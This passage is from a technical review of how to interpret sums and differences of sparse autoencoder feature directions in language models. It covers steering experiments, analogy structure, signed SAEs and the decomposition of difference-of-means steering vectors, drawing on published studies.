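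The evidence that they do is mixed. Pair terms did not noticeably improve reconstruction. With TopK SAEs on GPT-2 Small, the squared error was 0.55 for PolySAE and 0.52 for the ordinary SAE, and the errors were similar in the other models. But single PolySAE features were usually better than ordinary SAE features at predicting labels such as a text's language or topic.

Of the roughly 50 million pairs among the 10,000 most active features, about 292,000 (0.6%) had a non-negligible pair term. Koromilas and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to score 70,000 of these pairs on how well they matched the combined concept, and 8,550 (12%) scored above 0.9. They gave it each feature's top tokens and texts in which both features fired, so a high score shows that the texts fit the combined concept, but not that the pair term represents it. It is also hard to say whether 12% is high without scores for pairs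 that lack a pair term.

Their steering experiment is more relevant to sum composites because it leaves out the pair terms. For each of 27 compounds, they added $d_i + d_j$, times a coefficient, to layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, using directions from PolySAE and from an ordinary SAE. They measured how highly the model ranked the target word as the next token on 12 prompts per compound, such as "The controversial cross-border pipeline project is called the".

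PolySAE sums improved the target's rank over no steering in 230 of 324 cases and worsened it in 3. They beat the ordinary SAE's sums on 21 of the 27 compounds, and their average advantage across all 27 was 41.5 ranks. In one example, the features were for Canada and oil, and the target was Keystone. The PolySAE sum produced "Keystone XL", the ordinary sum produced "Trans Mountain pipeline", and the unsteered model wrote about the Trans-Pacific Partnership. But Trans Mountain is also a Canadian oil pipeline, so "Canada plus oil" describes both pipelines equally well and doesn't determine which one the sum should produce.

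The comparison between the two kinds of SAE also doesn't separate the effect of a sum's direction from the effect of its strength. The paper doesn't report the steering coefficient or the norms of the sums, or describe matching them across the two SAEs. PolySAE's decoder doesn't constrain the length of its feature directions, so its sums could be longer. In several of the examples, the text steered with the ordinary SAE is identical to the unsteered text, which could be because the sum points the wrong way or because the steering is too weak. The choice of compounds also favours PolySAE, because they come from the paper's own examples of interactions that PolySAE captures.

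Cosines do not depend on vector length. For each compound, Koromilas and colleagues computed a difference-of-means vector from 20 sentences containing the compound and 20 without it, and compared that vector with the sum of the features.

| Source of $d_i + d_j$ | Mean cosine with the compound's difference of means | Spread across compounds | Compounds on which it came closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 0.311 | 0.158 | 2 |
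| PolySAE | 0.372 | 0.093 | 11 |

The remaining 14 compounds were ties. A cosine of 0.31 is well above chance, since random directions in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions typically have cosines of about ±0.04. It is still a weak match, at an angle of 72 degrees. Part of the mismatch may be noise, because the difference of means is based on only 40 sentences.

This result also doesn't show that both members contribute. For two unit directions with cosine $r$ between them, and cosines $c_1$ and $c_2$ with the compound's direction, the sum's cosine with the compound's direction is

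$$\frac{c_1 + c_2}{\sqrt{2 + 2r}}$$

Suppose the two features in a sum are perpendicular. If each has a cosine of 0.22 with the compound's direction, their sum has a cosine of 0.31, so adding them improved the match. If one has a cosine of 0.44 and the other has 0, the sum also has a cosine of 0.31, but the first feature alone would have matched better. Reporting each feature's cosine would distinguish these cases. Testing whether the sum represents the compound or only the presence of both parts would also require a second difference of means, taken from sentences that mention the two parts without forming the compound.

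### What happens to "shovel" in "yellow shovel"

The both-present reading predicts that a phrase combining two concepts activates the features of both. Bolik and colleagues, whose noun and adjective test is described above, call this union consistency. They first checked it on synthetic activations with up to 100 nearly perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions, each switched on independently 20% of the time. They compared the features the SAE activated for two directions given separately with those it activated for their sum. The overlap, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either, was mostly between 0.8 and 1. It stayed high with 5,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, provided the SAE was wide enough. These inputs were sums by construction, so the result shows that an SAE can detect both directions when its input is a sum.

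In language models, the researchers compared the features active on the noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". Adding adjectives typically removed 20–60% of the noun's features. The share rose with the number of adjectives and often with depth in the model. The pattern was broadly similar in Gemma 3 models from 270M to 27B parameters, GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The researchers did not score whether the noun also gained the adjective's features, so they tested the full union only on synthetic data. But losing that many of the noun's features is enough to show that the union does not hold in these models.

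The measure counts a barely active feature the same as a fully active one, so how serious the loss is depends on how strongly the missing features were firing. Some of the losses look mild. In a 270M-parameter Gemma model, up to about 60% of the lost features in the middle layers had been active on the phrase at an earlier layer. Around 80% of these were now close to their activation threshold on the noun.

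Two standard explanations, interference and feature absorption, don't seem to account for the losses. Bolik and colleagues think interference between the adjective's direction and the noun's features is too small to explain the whole effect. Absorption happens when a specific feature fires in place of a more general one. Matryoshka SAEs, which train several nested dictionaries at once to reduce absorption, still lost features at similar rates.

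To find the direction the model uses for "yellow shovel", a researcher should run the model on that phrase and measure its activations rather than add the "yellow" and "shovel" features.

### Single features that are already sums

An SAE might also have a single feature for "yellow shovel", depending partly on what training rewards. Suppose every input combines one colour, yellow or red, with one object, shovel or bucket. The four concepts have perpendicular unit directions, and each has strength 1 when present. A dictionary of four features can reconstruct these inputs perfectly in two ways.

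| What the four features stand for | Active features per input | Total activation |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow, red, shovel, bucket | 2 | 2 |
| Yellow shovel, yellow bucket, red shovel, red bucket | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

A combined feature with the direction (yellow + shovel)/√2 fires at √2 on a yellow shovel, whereas separate yellow and shovel features would each fire at 1, for a total of 2. A penalty on total activation therefore favours the combined features, even though four simple concepts generated the data. A TopK SAE that allows one active feature can only use the combined features.

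With ten colours and ten objects, representing each colour and object separately takes 20 features, while representing every combination takes 100. A small dictionary therefore has to keep colours and objects separate, but a large one has room for every combination. In the synthetic data used by Bolik and colleagues, each direction was active independently of the others, which may be why wide SAEs mostly kept the directions separate. Concepts in real text are much more correlated.

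To look for combined features in a real dictionary, one can train a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the first SAE's feature directions instead of on activations. The meta-SAE rewrites each feature direction as a sparse sum of other directions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. In one example, a feature for Einstein broke down into scientist, Germany and famous person. Bolik and colleagues cite the paper for the view that SAE features are not atomic.

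Leask and colleagues also inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some added information that the smaller SAE had missed, while others could replace features it already had. Small dictionaries therefore leave out information, and large ones contain features that can be broken down further, so no dictionary size gives a unique set of basic units. A meta-SAE has the same problem because it also has a dictionary size.

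This affects how one reads a sum. If the dictionary has separate features for yellow and shovel, adding them gives yellow and shovel in equal parts. If it has yellow shovel and yellow bucket, adding those gives

$$\frac{2 \times \text{yellow} + \text{shovel} + \text{bucket}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

This sum has a cosine of 0.82 with yellow and 0.41 with each object. The two features have equal weights, but the sum represents yellow more strongly than either object. Similarly, adding a Germany feature to the Einstein feature would count Germany twice.

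### Shared parts and split concepts

Direct evidence for the shared-part reading is scarce. One indirect test is whether words from the same category, such as "hawk" and "penguin", activate the same features. Bolik and colleagues grouped words by how many active features they shared. The groups roughly matched human categories, but no better than groups based on cosines between the model's ordinary activations. Within a category, a word's feature overlap with the category name was essentially unrelated to how typical people consider that member. So the features that "hawk" and "penguin" share represent "bird" only loosely.

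Reading a sum as a pooled estimate has more support, mainly from steering. If feature splitting leaves each of several similar features with only part of a concept, adding them could recover more of it. Liu and colleagues' neighbour method uses this idea. It selects the top-ranked "core" features and their neighbours from one pool of high-scoring features, and keeps the total number of features fixed.

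Combining the method with each of four ways of scoring features raised success rates in all 24 comparisons across three tasks on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B. The median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points, and gains ranged from 0.02 to 4.5 points. On the larger Gemma-3-12B, success rates rose in 11 of 12 comparisons.

Comparing it with other ways of choosing features helps explain why it works. These are the success rates for reducing toxic output in Gemma-2-2B when features are scored by their difference in mean activation.

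| Features in the composite | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Top-scoring features | 68.6% |
| Core features only | 65.6% |
| Core plus random features from the pool | 67.0% |
| Ten times as many top-scoring features | 66.2% |
| Core plus nearest neighbours | 70.2% |

Neighbours beat random additions from the same pool by 3.2 points here, and by 2.0 to 6.1 points across all four scoring methods. That is what the pooled-estimate reading predicts. (The top-scoring features reached 73.8% in the main results for the same model and task, so the rates in this table are best compared only with each other.)

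However, similar features also add up to a longer vector. Liu and colleagues reduce the weights of the neighbours, which shortens the sum. Even so, the gain is clear evidence of a better direction only if the compared composites have equal lengths.

The neighbours don't look much like fragments of one concept. Liu and colleagues list the five top-scoring features for this task with two neighbours each. An anger feature has sensible neighbours, including one for profanity and strong negative emotions, at a cosine of 0.20. But the highest cosine in the list, 0.54, is between a feature for differing perspectives in relationships and one for women's health issues in the workplace. A feature for medical test results has a cosine of 0.44 with one for punctuation marks. Some of the labels may be wrong, given how often Meng and colleagues found inaccurate explanations. Even so, a high cosine between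 two directions is not enough to show that they are parts of the same concept. Before adding neighbours to a composite, it is worth reading the texts that activate them and steering with each one alone to see whether it has the intended effect.

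## What a difference of features means

A standard SAE can produce the sum of two feature directions by activating both features, but it usually can't produce their difference because it can't subtract. Training therefore never tests the effect of subtracting a feature direction from an activation that didn't contain it.

Suppose feature B has activation $f_B$ on some text, and we subtract $c\,d_B$ from the reconstruction:

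$$\hat{x} - c\,d_B = b_d + \sum_{i \neq B} f_i\, d_i + (f_B - c)\, d_B$$

If $f_B$ is 3 and $c$ is 2, B ends up at strength 1, which is an ordinary state for the SAE. If $f_B$ is 0, B ends up at −2, which the SAE can only represent using other features. In the toy SAE, minus the formal direction is (−1, 0), which equals 2.14 times legal text plus 2.86 times slang. The encoder instead returns only slang, at 0.8. We can't learn much about what "not formal" means from either result, because both depend on which other feature directions happen to lie on that side of the space.

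A feature activation of zero can also come from either a zero or a negative dot product with the feature's encoder vector. The toy activation (2.6, 0.8) had a dot product of −2.56 with slang's encoder vector, which ReLU turned into 0. If a model stores the opposite of a concept on the negative side of that concept's direction, an ordinary SAE therefore needs a second feature to represent the opposite.

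### Three meanings of "happy minus sad"

"Happy minus sad" could mean happiness with any sadness removed, a push toward the opposite of sadness, or a scale that runs from sad to happy. A made-up two-dimensional example shows how these differ. The first coordinate is how emotional a text is, and the second is how positive it is. The happy direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the sad direction is (0.8, −0.6), so they are equally emotional but differ in how positive they are. In a farewell letter, the happy feature activates at 3 and the sad feature at 2. In a birthday card, only the happy feature activates, at 3, and in a recipe, neither does.

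| Text | Activation | Set sad to zero | Subtract 2 × sad | Add 2 × (happy − sad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farewell letter | (4.0, 0.6) | (2.4, 1.8) | (2.4, 1.8) | (4.0, 3.0) |
| Birthday card | (2.4, 1.8) | (2.4, 1.8) | (0.8, 3.0) | (2.4, 4.2) |
| Recipe | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (−1.6, 1.2) | (0, 2.4) |

"Happy without sad" corresponds to setting the sad feature to zero. This changes the letter but not the card or the recipe, where the feature is already zero. The amount to subtract, $f_{\text{sad}}(x)\, d_{\text{sad}}$, varies from text to text, while a composite direction subtracts the same amount everywhere. The two therefore match only on texts that happen to contain the right amount of sadness.

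"The opposite of sad" corresponds to subtracting the sad direction on its own. This assumes that the negative side of the direction means something. In the example, the subtraction makes the recipe more positive but also less emotional than a text with no emotion, and it is hard to say what such a text would be like.

The difference, happy minus sad, is (0, 1.2) and corresponds to "the axis from sad to happy". The emotional part that the two features share cancels, leaving only the change in how positive the text is. This axis can be meaningful even if the negative of the sad feature means nothing by itself, as long as sad and happy texts differ mainly along it.

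### Word vectors and parallelograms

People expect differences to be meaningful largely because of word embeddings, which represent each word as a single vector. The analogy "man is to king as woman is to queen" holds if king − man ≈ queen − woman, so that the four vectors approximately form a parallelogram. This is the axis reading plus the claim that the same displacement relates many pairs of words.

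Language models have a weaker version of this structure. Feucht, Wallace and Bau, in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, passed country and capital names through Llama-2-7b after the words "She travelled to", and used the activation at each name's last token as its word vector. With raw activations, the vector nearest to the result of the arithmetic was the right answer at most about half the time. Transforming the activations with a matrix built from the weights of attention heads that copy word meanings raised accuracy to about what the model achieves when prompted with the same task. Another matrix, built from heads that copy text verbatim, raised accuracy on analogies such as code − coding = dance − dancing from about 30% to about 80%.

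A word's activation contains many kinds of information, so the difference between two activations reflects every way the words differ. Li and colleagues ran into this problem when they searched for parallelograms among the decoder vectors of SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and found mostly noise. To find out why, they examined the model's early-layer activations for pairs of words with known relations, such as a country and its capital. These didn't form clean parallelograms either.

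One cause was word length. The main direction of variation in the layer 0 activations mostly corresponded to it. "Vienna" is one letter shorter than "Austria", while "Bern" is seven letters shorter than "Switzerland", so the two differences don't match even though both pairs are a country and its capital.

Li and colleagues removed such distractors with linear discriminant analysis, which needs to know which relation each difference belongs to. It looks for directions $a$ that maximise

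$$\frac{a^\top S_{\text{between}}\, a}{a^\top S_{\text{within}}\, a}$$

where $S_{\text{between}}$ measures how much the average differences vary from one relation to another, and $S_{\text{within}}$ measures how much differences vary inside a relation. Word length varies a lot among country–capital pairs, so it scores badly and drops out. After this projection, the differences formed much tighter clusters and the parallelograms and trapezoids became visible. Some of that improvement follows from the method, because it chooses the projection that best separates the known relations. Fitting the projection on some word pairs and checking it on others would show how much of the structure is real.

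The paper's abstract presents these shapes as part of the structure of SAE dictionaries, but the clean examples came from model activations, so they are weak evidence about differences between feature directions.

SAE features may also lack parallelograms because the dictionary already separates the concepts involved. The analogy works because "king" combines being royal with being male, so subtracting "man" removes the maleness and leaves the royalty. If a dictionary has separate features for royalty and maleness, no subtraction is needed to isolate royalty. Parallelograms should appear where a dictionary has combined features. For example, yellow shovel − yellow bucket equals red shovel − red bucket if each feature is the sum of a colour and an object. A search for parallelograms that finds mostly noise could therefore mean that the dictionary separates concepts well or that its directions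 are noisy.

### Antonyms and reversed directions

The opposite of a feature's direction is usually not the direction of the feature with the opposite meaning. If it were, features for antonyms such as happy and sad would have a cosine near −1. In a small informal experiment on 20 pairs of antonym features, at layers 10 and 20 of public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, the average cosine was close to that of randomly chosen features. If happy and sad are perpendicular, subtracting the sad direction from an activation does not increase its component along happy.

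Asking a model to describe a reversed direction leads to a similar conclusion. Meng and colleagues reversed the sign of the injection coefficient for their model that explains injected features. They show three pairs of features.

| Feature | Explanation | Explanation when reversed | Cosine between the pair's directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | lessons learned | lesson plan | 0.090 |
| B | lessons | lesson plan | |
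| C | recent events and time | dates and years | 0.178 |
| D | recent events | dates and years | |
| E | accessing information or services | to do | 0.002 |
| F | more information | how to do something | |

The reversed explanations stay close to the original topic. None of them is an opposite, and many concepts, such as lessons, have no obvious opposite. Two features with similar meanings get similar explanations after reversal, even though their directions are almost perpendicular.

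Meng and colleagues suggest that their model captures how meaning changes with the sign of a direction. Alternatively, the model may be responding to the topic but not the sign, because it learned only from features injected with a positive sign and a reversed direction is unlike anything in its training. The researchers selected these cases and trained the model once. To measure how common the pattern is, one could reverse a random sample of features and check whether people can match the explanation of each reversed feature to that of the original.

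Steering with a reversed direction can also fail to reverse the effect for a purely mathematical reason. For a moderate coefficient $c$, the change in the model's score for some output word is roughly

$$\Delta(c) = c\,L + c^2 Q$$

where $L$ and $Q$ depend on the direction and the text. Changing the sign of $c$ flips the first term but not the second. With $L$ = 1 and $Q$ = 3, adding the direction at $c$ = 1 changes the score by 4, and subtracting it changes the score by −1 + 3 = 2, so both make the word more likely. When $c$ is very small, the first term dominates for almost any direction. An exact reversal at a tiny coefficient therefore says nothing about whether the direction is a meaningful axis.

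### Features that do point in opposite directions

Some feature directions come in nearly opposite pairs. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied dense features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens. They scored every feature by the strongest match it has with another:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\, \cos(d_i, d_j)$$

When both cosines are near −1, their product is near 1. Two near-duplicates would also score near 1, but Sun and colleagues did not find such pairs among the dense features. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The same pattern appeared in SAEs for GPT-2 and Gemma, and with both TopK and JumpReLU encoders. A JumpReLU encoder sets activations below a learned threshold to zero.

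In such a pair, one feature is active on the positive side of a line and the other on the negative side. The lines seem to come from the language model. When Sun and colleagues removed the space spanned by the dense features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what remained, it learned far fewer dense features. Some lines have a clear interpretation, such as distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph.

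Some differences of features mean different things in different texts. For one pair at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, one side tracked facts about a casino and the other tracked the search for a buyer in one text, while in another text they tracked healthcare and a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered with such pairs and had a language model judge which side's examples each continuation resembled. For the pairs that steered best, the model rated 2–5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53–80% when they came from other texts. The contrast between the two sides therefore seems real but depends on the text, so a fixed label like "happy minus sad" would not describe it.

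This may also explain why the most strongly opposed feature pairs in the antonym experiment had unrelated labels. One pair, labeled sports injuries and celestial bodies, had a cosine of −0.96. If these are dense features, automatic labels based on a few strong examples could easily fail to describe what the line shared by the two features represents.

Two features can also point in opposite directions without being related in meaning. In the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, features ended up opposite each other only because they were rarely active together.

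### SAEs with negative activations

If some concepts lie on a line with two meaningful ends, an SAE could represent each with a single signed feature. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that the ban on negative activations is a design choice that the linear representation hypothesis doesn't require. A gender feature could have a positive activation for "king" and a negative one for "queen". A standard SAE has to split it into two features with opposite directions, or represent only one end.

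AbsTopK, an alternative to TopK, keeps the activations with the largest absolute values and preserves their signs. If the encoder computes (3, −4, 1, −0.5) and two features may be active, TopK keeps 3 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps 3 and −4. The AbsTopK reconstruction is then $3d_1 - 4d_2$ plus the baseline. This kind of SAE is therefore trained to reconstruct inputs by subtracting features as well as adding them.

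Zhu and colleagues show a feature that is positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. Across four language models, AbsTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK and JumpReLU SAEs at most levels of sparsity. It was also slightly better for steering. On Qwen3-4B at layer 18, steering raised a safety score on harmful requests from 17.0 to 81.3 with AbsTopK, 78.2 with TopK and 80.6 with a difference-of-means vector. Across the four combinations of model and layer tested, AbsTopK beat TopK by 0.4 to 3.1 points, but it beat the difference-of-means vector in only one of them.

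AbsTopK does not always reconstruct better than TopK. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that it reconstructed worse on both Pythia-160M and the vision model DINOv2, and suggests that differences in training may explain the result.

To read a contrast, we need to know whether the two signs of a feature have opposite meanings, and better reconstruction wouldn't show that. Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) tested this directly. They designed an SAE with signed activations and trained it on Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. They then sampled 150 features that use both signs and collected 12 texts for each side. Two language models described each side and then judged how the two sides were related, without knowing which kind of SAE the texts came from.

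| Pairs of sides judged | Unrelated |
|---|---|
| Signed features in their SAE | 64% |
| Signed features in AbsTopK | 59% |
| Features with nearly opposite directions in a standard Gated SAE | 63% |
| Sides taken from different features at random | 65% |

Of the 135 features on which the judges agreed, only 2 (1.5%) had sides with clearly opposed meanings. One of them contrasted concrete, countable nouns with abstract plurals. The man–woman feature therefore looks like a rare case. The audit could have missed some oppositions, because the judges' agreement was moderate and both judges found both sides at least partly interpretable for only 36% of the features. But the signed features did no better than random pairings. Wieciech and colleagues point out that training doesn't favor pairing concepts by meaning, but pairs concepts that rarely occur together if this helps reconstruction.

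Positive and negative values of the same signed feature nevertheless had opposite effects on the model. Wieciech and colleagues set each feature to a strongly positive value, then a strongly negative one, and compared how the two settings changed the probabilities of all possible next tokens. They scored each comparison on a scale from 1 (exactly opposite changes) to −1 (the same changes). Their signed features averaged 0.83, and AbsTopK features scored between 0.83 and 0.99. Adding and subtracting a random direction of the same length scored −0.35 to −0.49, because both mostly damaged the prediction in similar ways.

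Pairs of standard features with nearly opposite directions scored −0.38 to −0.71, no better than random directions. We therefore can't assume that a nearly opposite pair in a standard SAE acts as one axis, though these pairs weren't chosen for being dense like those of Sun and colleagues. For the signed features, reversing the sign reliably reverses the effect, but ordinary language usually has no opposite names for the two effects.

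### When the negative member adds something

A contrast composite can differ from its positive member in two ways. It may point in a different direction, and its negative member may have an effect of its own. The first depends only on the cosine $r$ between the members. For two unit directions,

$$\cos(u_A - u_B,\; u_A) = \sqrt{\frac{1 - r}{2}}$$

| Cosine between A and B | Cosine of A − B with A |
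|---|---|
| −0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 |

When A and B are nearly opposite, A − B points in almost the same direction as A and is about twice as long, so the contrast adds nothing. When they are similar, most of A cancels and the contrast isolates what distinguishes them, though the result is short and sensitive to error. Contrasts are most useful when A and B share something irrelevant, as happy and sad share emotion in the example above. When A and B are perpendicular, nothing cancels, so including B matters only if subtracting it is useful in itself.

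The antonym experiment included a steering test in which GPT-4o judged the mood of 20 sampled replies to "How are you?" for each setting. Steering with happy alone made 7 replies happier, while happy minus sad made 11 happier. Sad alone made 8 sadder, while sad minus happy made 12 sadder. Subtracting happy or sad on its own left most replies unchanged. Each contrast shifted four more replies than its positive feature alone, but with only 20 replies per setting, that gap could easily be chance. It could also come from the contrast's greater length, which is 1.41 times that of the single feature if the two directions are perpendicular and keep their weights.

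A more informative check is to steer texts on which the sad feature doesn't fire, once with happy and once with happy − sad, keeping the weight on happy the same. If the outputs barely differ, there is no evidence that minus sad means anything on its own. Any benefit on other texts probably comes from removing sadness that was already there, and setting the sad feature to zero where it fires would remove it without disturbing anything else.

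If the outputs differ, the cause may be the extra length or the disturbance from adding any vector. One can test for this by replacing sad with several unrelated features that have about the same cosine with happy, so that the composites match in length and in cosine with happy. Subtracting sad adds meaning beyond happy alone only if it makes the texts more cheerful than subtracting the unrelated features does. The comparison is cleanest for the next token, or while sad stays inactive, because the model may start writing sad text during a long continuation.

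The same check applies to detectors, where a subtracted feature can add a lot to the score without firing. In the toy SAE, the formal direction minus the slang direction is (1.8, 0.6), and its dot product with the activation (2.6, 0.8) is 5.16. The formal direction contributes 2.6 of this, and subtracting the slang direction contributes the other 2.56, about half, even though slang's activation on this text is 0. Subtracting the encoder's activations instead gives 2 − 0 = 2, the same score as formal alone.

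## Expressing a difference-of-means vector in features

Someone with a difference-of-means vector that steers well may want to know which composite of features matches it. This reverses the task so far, which started from the composite. Running the vector through the SAE's encoder as if it were an activation usually gives a misleading answer, because encoding a difference is not the same as taking the difference of two encodings.

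Suppose a feature fires at 3 on the positive texts and at 5 on the negative texts. Encoding both and subtracting gives 3 − 5 = −2. Encoding the difference can't give −2, because a standard SAE has no negative activations. What it does give depends on the feature's offset. Let $a_i(x) = e_i \cdot x + b_i$ be the encoder's output before ReLU, with all constant terms collected in $b_i$. Then

$$a_i(x^+ - x^-) = a_i(x^+) - a_i(x^-) + b_i$$

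An offset of −1 gives −3, which ReLU turns into 0. An offset of 10 gives 8, so the feature looks strongly positive even though it is more active on the negative texts.

The toy SAE has no offsets, but the two methods still give different results, for example, when one formal text has activation (1, 0) and one casual text has activation (−0.8, −0.6).

| | Formal register | Legal text | Slang |
|---|---|---|---|
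| Encoding of the formal text | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Encoding of the casual text | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference of the encodings | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Encoding of the difference, (1.8, 0.6) | 1.35 | 0.75 | 0 |

The last two rows both decode to exactly (1.8, 0.6). But encoding the difference adds the legal text feature, which neither text activated, and omits the slang feature, which makes up the casual text. A perfect reconstruction therefore doesn't show that the decomposition is right.

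With many texts, one should also encode each text before averaging. If a feature's output before ReLU is 6 on half of the positive texts and −6 on the other half, its average activation is 3, but encoding the average activation vector gives 0.

### What the encoder does with a steering vector

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, studied this problem in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B. Their main example was a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. They took 290 multiple-choice questions, appended a corrigible answer to one copy of each and a contrasting answer to another, and averaged the differences between the activations at the answer letter. They then ran this vector through the encoder of a public SAE with 16,384 features.

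For comparison, they also encoded a vector of zeros, which contains no information at all. These were the five strongest features for each.

| Feature | Activation for the corrigibility vector | Activation for the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 12695 | 22.64 | not in the top five |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 15471 | not in the top five | 11.84 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

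Vectors for six other behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, gave the same top two features. All seven vectors were much shorter than ordinary activations at that layer, so their dot products with the encoder vectors were small and the offsets mostly determined the result.

Rescaling the vector to the length of an ordinary activation did not help. Ordinary activations have components that are present whatever the text is about, and the encoder's offsets cancel them. For feature 4888, activations on random text give a strongly negative dot product, and an offset of about 86 brings the total close to zero. Subtracting one set of activations from another removes the shared component, and lengthening the difference doesn't restore it. Lengthening would make the problem worse for feature 4888, because the corrigibility vector already raises it from 89 to 95, and a vector ten times as long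 would raise it to about 149.

The other problem is that encoding the vector directly can't give any feature a negative weight. Mayne and colleagues encoded the positive and negative prompts separately and ranked features by the size of the difference in activation. Among the 100 largest differences, between 44 and 58 were negative, depending on the behaviour. But we would expect about half to be negative even if the features had nothing to do with the behaviour, since chance differences are as likely to be negative as positive. The counts therefore don't show that the negative features contribute to steering.

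A negative weight can also show up as a positive weight on the wrong feature. Feature 14004 fired strongly on the negative corrigibility prompts and not on the positive ones, so we would expect its weight to be negative. Its direction and that of feature 3517, which rarely fired on either kind of prompt, have a cosine of −0.82. The encoder gave 14004 an activation of 0 and 3517 a positive one, as the toy SAE did with slang and legal text.

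The correct description may depend on where the vector is added. If feature 14004 is active on a text, adding the vector reduces it; if not, the vector may activate feature 3517 instead. Mayne and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it. If they are right, a single list of features can't fully describe what a steering vector does.

### Other ways to find the weights

One can keep the SAE's feature directions and replace its encoder. Lewis Smith's companion piece to Conmy and Nanda's work in *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* describes gradient pursuit, an algorithm that searches for a small set of features and weights that best rebuild a given vector. On ordinary activations, it generally preserved the model's performance better than the SAE's own encoder with the same number of active features. It has no learned offsets, so short vectors cause no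 special difficulty. For steering vectors, it would need to allow negative weights, and it would still have to choose between subtracting feature 14004 and adding feature 3517.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead trains a small SAE on steering vectors, so they are the kind of input it has learned to reconstruct. The SAE has no decoder bias, so each reconstruction is just a weighted sum of directions. The weights are still non-negative, so opposite steering vectors need separate directions. Researchers also have to interpret the new directions, because they are not features from an existing dictionary.

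Mayne and colleagues propose encoding each side of the difference separately and subtracting the results. This keeps the encoder's inputs ordinary and allows negative weights, but each difference then includes the errors of two reconstructions. They left testing this method to future work.

### Google DeepMind's reconstruction test

Conmy and Nanda tried something similar earlier in 2024, using GPT-2 XL and an SAE with 131,072 features, most of which never fired. Each steering vector was the difference between the activations on two short prompts, so it was a difference of means with one text on each side.

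They measured the share of the model's continuations that contained words from a target list, such as words about weddings. To see how much the steering damaged the model, they also measured its prediction loss on ordinary text while they added the vector. A larger coefficient usually raises both the share and the loss, so they varied the coefficient and compared whole curves. One vector is better than another if it produces the same share with a lower loss.

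The wedding vector was the activation for "I talk about weddings constantly" minus the activation for "I do not talk about weddings constantly". Conmy and Nanda passed both activations through the SAE and subtracted the outputs, which kept every active feature and dropped only the reconstruction error. The reconstructed vector had a notably worse trade-off than the original at medium lengths and a slightly better one at small and large lengths. The error therefore seems to have been useful, at least at medium lengths.

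Choosing features by hand worked much worse. A sum of the interpretable features from the positive prompt had a worse trade-off than the original vector throughout. Subtracting the top three or five features that were active only on the negative prompt greatly improved a similar composite. This shows that negative features can affect steering, which Mayne and colleagues' counts do not show. The effect may be specific to these prompts, though, because they differ in length, and at the last position the negative prompt's "constantly" was paired with a padding space. Conmy and Nanda could not explain why subtracting these features helped.

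The full anger vector was the activation on "Anger" minus the activation on "Calm". The strongest feature on "Anger" accounted for only 16% of the total activation there, but steering with that feature alone gave more angry continuations than the full vector did for the same damage. A feature that matches the full vector poorly can therefore still be a better steering vector. However, the success measure counted words, which favours a feature closely tied to angry vocabulary.

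### Working in feature space

Encoding each text first leads to an exact formula. An activation is its reconstruction plus an error $\epsilon$. Averaging over each set and subtracting cancels the baseline $b_d$ and leaves

$$\bar{x}^+ - \bar{x}^- = \sum_i \big(\bar{f}_i^{\,+} - \bar{f}_i^{\,-}\big)\, d_i + \big(\bar{\epsilon}^{\,+} - \bar{\epsilon}^{\,-}\big)$$

The sum is a contrast composite in which each feature's weight is the difference in its average activation between the two sets. The formula that Liu and colleagues use instead weights each feature by its average activation on one set.

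The sum may include thousands of features, so most methods keep only some of them. SAE-CAA, a baseline in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, keeps a chosen number of the most positive and most negative weights, decodes them, and scales the result to length 1. CAA stands for contrastive activation addition, a common name for steering with a difference of means.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, call their method SDCV. It also takes account of how much each feature varies within the two sets, and ranks features by

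$$s_i = \frac{\big|\bar{f}_i^{\,+} - \bar{f}_i^{\,-}\big|}{V_i^+ + V_i^-}$$

where $V_i^+$ and $V_i^-$ are the variances of the feature's activation on the positive and negative texts. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), a paper on steering models that control robots, compares its own method with an SAE baseline that has no fixed number of features. One filter in this baseline drops very rare features, and a ratio filter drops those whose smaller average is more than half of the larger one. Three made-up features show how far these rules can disagree.

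| Feature | Positive average | Negative average | Sum of variances | Difference | SDCV score | Smaller average ÷ larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| B | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.2 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 4 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

SAE-CAA, limited to one feature of each sign, keeps A and C. SDCV ranks B first, and the ratio filter keeps only B. SAE-CAA stays closest to the original vector because it keeps the features that contribute most to it. SDCV and the ratio filter favour features that separate the two sets cleanly, even if those features contribute little to the vector.

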